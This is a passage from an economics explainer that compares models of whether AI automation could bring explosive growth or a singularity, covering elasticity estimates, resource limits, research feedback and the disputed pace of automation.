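Erdil and Besiroglu reply that a finite gain can still mean very fast growth while it lasts. They define explosive growth as a rise in world output of at least 30% a year. A hundredfold gain, their example for ρ = −1, would allow more than 17 years of growth at that pace, and a tenfold gain almost nine. They cite a 2020 study by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, who estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States is between 0.45 and 0.87, which puts ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that only values of ρ below about −2 would prevent a massive rise in output.

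Other estimates fall in that range. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature survey by Gechert and colleagues (2022) that finds an average elasticity of 0.3, and studies that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They argue that all these figures are upper bounds for the elasticity between tasks. When machines become cheaper, firms use them for more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks are. They therefore use 0.3 (ρ = −2.33). As further evidence, they point to computers, whose share of income in American business has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 although computing power has increased enormously. With an elasticity above one, that share should have risen.

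At an elasticity of 0.3, the reply depends on how easily inputs move and whether f = 0.9 is realistic. The 2.7-fold gain with inputs fixed allows less than four years of growth at 30%, while the 27-fold gain with inputs free to move allows more than twelve. Nobody can observe the share of tasks directly, but Jones and Tonetti show that, if inputs stay put, the first formula also works with those tasks' share of spending in place of f. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by only 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of output, would add 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and less than 20% at 0.3. A value of 0.9 would mean that AI becomes infinitely productive at nearly everything people now pay for, including most physical work.

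Erdil and Besiroglu concede other weaknesses. Machines will not be infinitely productive, and if they only multiply the input to each task by ten, output rises at most tenfold even with full automation. The gain could also arrive slowly, since a 10,000-fold rise spread evenly over 80 years is only 12% a year. But they consider an even spread unlikely, because automating the last tasks raises output the most. With ρ = −1 and free movement, output quadruples when the first half of tasks becomes infinitely productive, and it also quadruples when the share rises from 98% to 99%. A steady pace of automation would therefore produce slow growth at first and extremely fast growth near the end.

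The formula also treats the total supply of workers and machines as fixed. If machines do the remaining tasks, the economy can build more machines, just as it can build more power plants even when their efficiency cannot improve. Output is then proportional to capital and grows at a constant rate. If an economy invests a quarter of its output and loses 5% of its machines each year, it grows by 5% a year when machines produce 40% of their value annually, and by 45% when they produce twice their value. Aghion and colleagues accept this, and add that growth would accelerate if the remaining tasks could still improve somewhat. Limits on efficiency therefore rule out a singularity but allow very fast growth until the economy runs short of something that machines cannot make.

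### Land, energy and raw materials

Aghion and colleagues argue from natural laws and do not model the scarcity of natural resources. Trammell and Korinek model it in the 2025 revision of their survey. If a resource is in fixed supply and strictly essential, meaning that its elasticity of substitution is below one, it eventually stops growth even when machines do all the work. Its owners' share of income then approaches 100%.

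Erdil and Besiroglu do not expect natural resources to impose such a hard limit soon. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and this share is not rising noticeably. Humanity uses less than 1/5,000 of the energy that sunlight delivers to the earth's surface. If energy use rose in step with output, 30% annual growth could continue for about 32 years before humanity used as much energy as sunlight delivers. Land might run short sooner. By their figures, built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If output per square kilometre stayed the same, that would leave room for about 16 years of such growth. They conclude that physical limits will matter eventually but are too distant to prevent a period of explosive growth.

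Trammell and Korinek focus on a milder form of scarcity, the Cobb-Douglas case. If machines do all the work and resources W receive 5% of income, output is

Y = A · K^0.95 · W^0.05

With W fixed, output grows at g_A + 0.95·g_K. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, which gives

g_Y = g_A/0.05 = 20·g_A

If the production of goods is fully automated but still depends on a fixed resource, output grows at 20% a year when technology improves by 1% a year. Without automation, when capital's share is about a third, the same progress gives growth of only 1.5%. The fixed resource prevents the Type I explosion that full automation of goods would otherwise cause, but growth still settles at a constant rate more than ten times today's.

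This calculation holds technical progress steady. If machines also do the research, more output means faster progress, and the feedback strength γ determines what happens. The exponent on capital in goods production is 0.95 and σ is 1. For research, the usual estimate of the returns ratio r is a third. Therefore

γ = 1/(1−0.95) · 1/3 ≈ 6.7

Here γ is far above one, so the milder form of scarcity does not prevent a singularity. It would do so only if resources received more than a third of income. A singularity also does not require fully automated research, since a machine share of 15% is enough to bring γ to one.

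The result relies on the resource share staying at 5%, which the Cobb-Douglas case assumes. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs are often far below one over short periods, though higher over long ones. The share may have stayed low only because technology for using resources efficiently kept improving. If so, output in a fully automated economy would eventually grow only as fast as that technology improves, and with φ below zero this growth would slow.

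Before then, growth would keep accelerating until the resource share reached about a third. How long that takes depends on the elasticity. If the share starts at 5% and resources are not used more efficiently over time, output would rise about 2,000-fold by that point with an elasticity of 0.8, but only about sevenfold with an elasticity of 0.5. Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of acceleration, which is more plausible at the higher elasticity or if resource efficiency keeps improving.

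### The reward for innovation

In the models so far, the economy devotes a constant number of people, or a constant share of its output, to research regardless of what research earns. In the appendix to their paper, Aghion and colleagues let people choose between making goods and doing research. People do research only if they expect to earn at least as much from it as they would in production. The reward is a monopoly on the new product until somebody replaces it with a better one. Economists call this replacement creative destruction.

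Each innovation in the model takes two steps. A new general-purpose technology first arrives as a by-product of experience with the previous one, and AI makes this happen faster. Human researchers then have to invent a product that puts the technology to use. Aghion and colleagues argue that as the first step becomes instantaneous, the threat of a new product being replaced becomes so great that inventing it is no longer profitable. People then stop doing research, and growth falls to zero.

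The equations in the appendix do not support so strong a conclusion. In them, innovators keep earning profits until the next product arrives, and that product still has to wait for human research. When the first step takes no time, the equations reduce to the appendix's basic model, in which innovation has only the human step, people do research, and the economy grows. A faster first step does lower the reward for research, but growth would disappear only if innovators lost their profits as soon as the next technology appeared. Without that assumption, the human step limits growth in the same way as any other essential task that machines cannot do.

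Aghion and colleagues note that growth can become explosive again if machines can also perform the second step. They add that if speeding up the first step costs money, the incentive to pay for it disappears along with human research, so AI would not become fast enough to end growth. In a footnote, however, they say that a superintelligence might generate innovations at almost no cost, in which case growth would again fall to zero.

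Trammell and Korinek find a similar obstacle in a wider class of growth models, many of which use only capital in research. If innovations arrived ever faster, each innovator's monopoly would shorten towards nothing, so firms invest only up to the point where innovations are still far enough apart to be profitable. In these models, fully automating research may not raise the growth rate at all. But this creative destruction limits only the pace of technical progress, so fully automated production would still lead to a Type I explosion as long as technology improves at a steady rate.

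## How tight the bottlenecks are: estimates and simulations

In the Cobb-Douglas case, whether automated research leads to a singularity depends largely on how much additional research improves technology. Economists measure this with the research returns ratio r, the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research input rises by 1%. If research input grows by 3% a year for decades while technology grows by 1% a year, r is about a third.

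Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found roughly this value for the whole US economy. It corresponds to φ = −2 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas. The economists Ekerdt and Wu argue that counting researchers overstates the growth of research input, because an expanding profession draws in less able people. Their correction raises r to about three fifths. Estimates for single technologies are much higher, at about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software. These estimates don't apply to the whole economy, because they measure progress in units such as transistors per chip, and doubling that number raises total output by far less than doubling productivity at every task.

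When machines do all the research and σ is one, the second factor of the feedback strength is simply r, so that

γ = r/(1−α)

If α is 1/3, γ is 0.5 when r is 1/3 and 0.9 when r is 0.6. A singularity would require α to exceed 2/3 at the lower value of r and 0.4 at the higher one. In the Cobb-Douglas case, α equals capital's share of income, which Jones and Tonetti put at 42% for American private business in 2023. That is slightly above the second threshold and gives a γ of 1.03 when r is 0.6.

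This calculation holds capital's share fixed. With weak links, however, the share depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks and the pace of automation, so an estimate of r alone is not enough.

### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti try to measure that pace. In their model, every task has one productivity level for machines and another for people, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. When a firm first hands a task to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch by itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than a person would have. Growth in total factor productivity, meaning growth in output beyond what additional labour and capital explain, then has two parts:

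productivity growth = baseline + capital's share × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

The baseline consists of people getting better at their own tasks and of any progress that helps all tasks equally.

No official statistics record which tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated they were in each decade. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

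With an elasticity of 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks at that pace raises their effective productivity by 1.7%/(1−0.3), or about 2.4% a year. The measured rise is only 2.3%, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1%. Better machines must therefore account for essentially all of the 1.2% annual growth in total factor productivity. That requires machines to have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at the same kind of work. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950 while the existing machines kept improving, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then.

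These results are sensitive to ChatGPT's answers. If automation was actually half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, since work that is hard for people is often easy for machines.

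### Two futures and three endings

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti let automation arise within the model. The economy spends a constant share of its output on research, which improves the machines until they can take over more tasks. Automation raises output, which pays for more research and thus more automation. Research uses the same goods as everything else, so automating production also automates research.

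They set the elasticity at 0.3 and r at a third, and assume that people get 0.5% better at their own tasks each year. They choose the difficulty of the remaining tasks so that the model reproduces the automated share and capital's share of income since 1950. One scenario continues the historical pattern in private business. The other applies the record of the computer industry to the whole economy, with machines improving 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Since r is the same in both, the difference comes from how much ideas improve machines. A 1% increase in ideas makes machines about 4% better in the first scenario and 10% better in the second.

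History cannot reveal how the last few tasks will behave, so each scenario has three possible endings.

| Human tasks in the long run | Historical pattern continues | Whole economy follows computers |
|---|---|---|
| 3% stay human forever | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year |
| Human share shrinks towards zero | Growth slowly approaches 19% a year | Singularity |
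| Machines take over every task | Growth explodes | Singularity |

In the historical scenario, these endings make almost no difference for about 75 years. Growth accelerates from the start, but very slowly. In the newest figures, from slides Jones presented in May 2026, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.6% by 2075. Income per person is then about 15% higher than under steady growth.

Growth is much faster in the computer scenario. It starts at 4.7% a year and reaches 7.3% by 2030 and 13% by 2040, when incomes double about every five and a half years. By 2050 income per person is more than 23 times what the old trend would have produced. In the March draft, growth was slower, at 9.6% in 2040, but income still became infinite shortly before 2060. Jones and Tonetti call even this explosion slow, because the economy must first automate the remaining weak links.

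They also derive a counterpart to γ, which includes the effect of automation on growth. Approximately, it is

(w + x/(1−e))/g

where w is the yearly improvement in people's own work, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, e is the elasticity of substitution and g is current output growth. With w at 0.5%, e at 0.3 and g at 3%, an x of 1.7% gives a value of about one, and the computer industry's 4% gives about two. The more exact figures are 0.95 and 2.06.

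The historical scenario falls just short of explosive growth, by a margin much smaller than the uncertainty in its inputs. Raising the elasticity to 0.5 in the formula gives 1.3, above the threshold of one. The value in the January draft was also above one, yet output was only 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% by 2060. Small changes in the estimates therefore determine whether this economy explodes in the very long run but have little effect on its growth over the next few decades, while a faster pace of automation changes both.

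### The dispute over the pace

In his May slides, Jones says infinite software would make people "just 2% richer" if the elasticity is one half. If it is 0.3, the gain would be 0.7%.

The example holds everything else constant, including the flow of new ideas. If unlimited software also sped up research on chips, medicines or robots, most of the gain in GDP would come later. In his 2026 essay, Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth. He adds that weak links may delay the gains but bring the dangers sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm. For instance, someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system.

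Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones and to the newer simulations, objects mainly that the simulated growth is too slow. The post gives the simulations' elasticity as 0.2. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The post argues that AI broke with the long-term trend about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would show little of such a break.

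The post predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work around 2030. The elasticity between human and machine tasks would then no longer matter, because people would no longer perform any task that growth requires. Other inputs such as energy could still run short. This argument is sound if the robots arrive on time, and the model would then also produce much faster growth. But the evidence for the date is thin. The post extrapolates from rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks to physical work, and cites early results on robot dexterity. It does not show that robots can soon do the whole range of physical jobs reliably and cheaply. Conversable Economist mentions a further delay that better robots would not remove, because organisations and political institutions also have to adapt.

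Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, instead attributes the disagreement largely to economists' belief that bottlenecks seriously constrain growth. In a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts' forecasts likewise differed mainly because they expected different economic effects from highly capable AI, and much less because they expected AI to progress at different speeds. The two explanations overlap, however, because people can agree on what AI will be able to do by 2030 and still disagree about how quickly firms will hand over their remaining tasks.

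### Technologies that speed one another up

Davidson and colleagues model several linked research sectors and reach a far more explosive result than Jones and Tonetti. To see why the links matter, suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or chips eventually leads to a further 0.8% improvement in the same technology. Each loop would fade on its own. But if each 1% improvement also adds 0.3% to the other technology, a 1% improvement in both leads to a further 1.1% in both, and growth explodes. An estimate of r for a single technology can therefore understate the feedback in the whole system.

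Software is especially important because it can improve its own researchers without any new machines. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and H a fixed stock of computers. If AI does all the software research, the effective number of researchers is proportional to A·H, and

Ȧ = A^φ · (A·H)^λ

The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ+φ−1), so it rises over time if λ is greater than 1−φ, or equivalently, if r is above one. The estimates for software meet this condition, but those for the economy as a whole do not. Even for software, the equation omits a possible bottleneck. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on computers, and if these experiments are essential, more efficient AI researchers cannot fully make up for a fixed supply of computing power.

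Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. When AI fully automates software research and performs 5% of research tasks in the other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. The small contribution from the other sectors matters because it links them to the rapid progress in software. But the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so the six years do not include the time needed to automate it.

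### When automation outruns the bottlenecks

Davidson and colleagues argue that their result holds despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. The task model of Aghion, Jones and Jones shows why this can be true and how hard that condition is to meet.

With an elasticity below one, output can never exceed A·C·L, where C is the boost that workers get from concentrating on fewer tasks. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, C grows exponentially and is finite at every date. The same limit applies to research, so technology is also finite at every date if φ is below one. No amount of capital can then produce a singularity. For output to become infinite by some date, the human share of tasks must fall to zero by that date, which requires machines to take over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year.

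Aghion and colleagues touched on this in a footnote to the 2019 chapter. If automation outpaces the accumulation of capital, human work stops being the scarce input and output approaches A·K, as if machines made all the goods. Growth then accelerates as technology improves.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations contain the same mechanism. In the computer scenario, growth explodes even if the human share only shrinks towards zero, because better machines and higher wages keep speeding up automation. So the two papers agree that sufficiently rapid automation can overcome weak links. They differ in three assumptions about how soon this might happen:

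- Jones and Tonetti treat all tasks as hard to substitute, with an elasticity of 0.3. Davidson and colleagues obtain their main result without such bottlenecks and then ask whether adding them would change it.
- Jones and Tonetti begin with an economy in which machines take over 1.7% or 4% of the remaining tasks a year. Davidson and colleagues begin with one entire field of research already automated.
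- Jones and Tonetti use the economy-wide r of a third for all ideas. Davidson and colleagues base their simulation on the much faster recent progress in AI.

The pace of automation probably matters most. In Jones and Tonetti's model, making machines improve faster is enough to turn slow growth into an explosion, even if the elasticity and r stay the same. The returns to software research help explain why one explosion takes six years and the other about four decades, but so does the decision to start with software research fully automated.

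### Signs of faster automation

A change in the pace of automation should appear first in software. Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation in the software industry has already sped up to more than 4% of the remaining tasks a year, while in private business as a whole it has slowed slightly since 2000. In his May slides, Jones notes that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 outperformed every human candidate on the company's two-hour programming exam. Bayesian Investor cites measurements by the research group METR that show AI completing increasingly long tasks.

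Such results show that machines can take over substantial pieces of cognitive work, and that those pieces are quickly getting longer. They do not measure what share of the essential tasks in research remains human. An exam problem is already chosen and has a defined correct answer, but a research group has to choose its problem, obtain equipment and decide which results to trust. If even one of those steps is essential and still depends on people, much faster programming may do little to increase the rate of new ideas.

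Jones offers radiology as an example of this gap. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and automating it can make the rest more valuable. Self-driving cars have also developed slowly in the more than twenty years since a prominent 2005 competition for autonomous vehicles. Both examples suggest that the last tasks in a job can take a long time to automate. But they mostly concern systems built for one purpose, so they are weaker evidence about AI that can learn many kinds of work.

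The Baumol effect suggests a more direct test. If human tasks are the weak links in research, laboratories should spend a growing share of their budgets on them as AI makes other tasks cheaper. If that share instead falls towards zero while research output accelerates, machines are taking over the weak links too.
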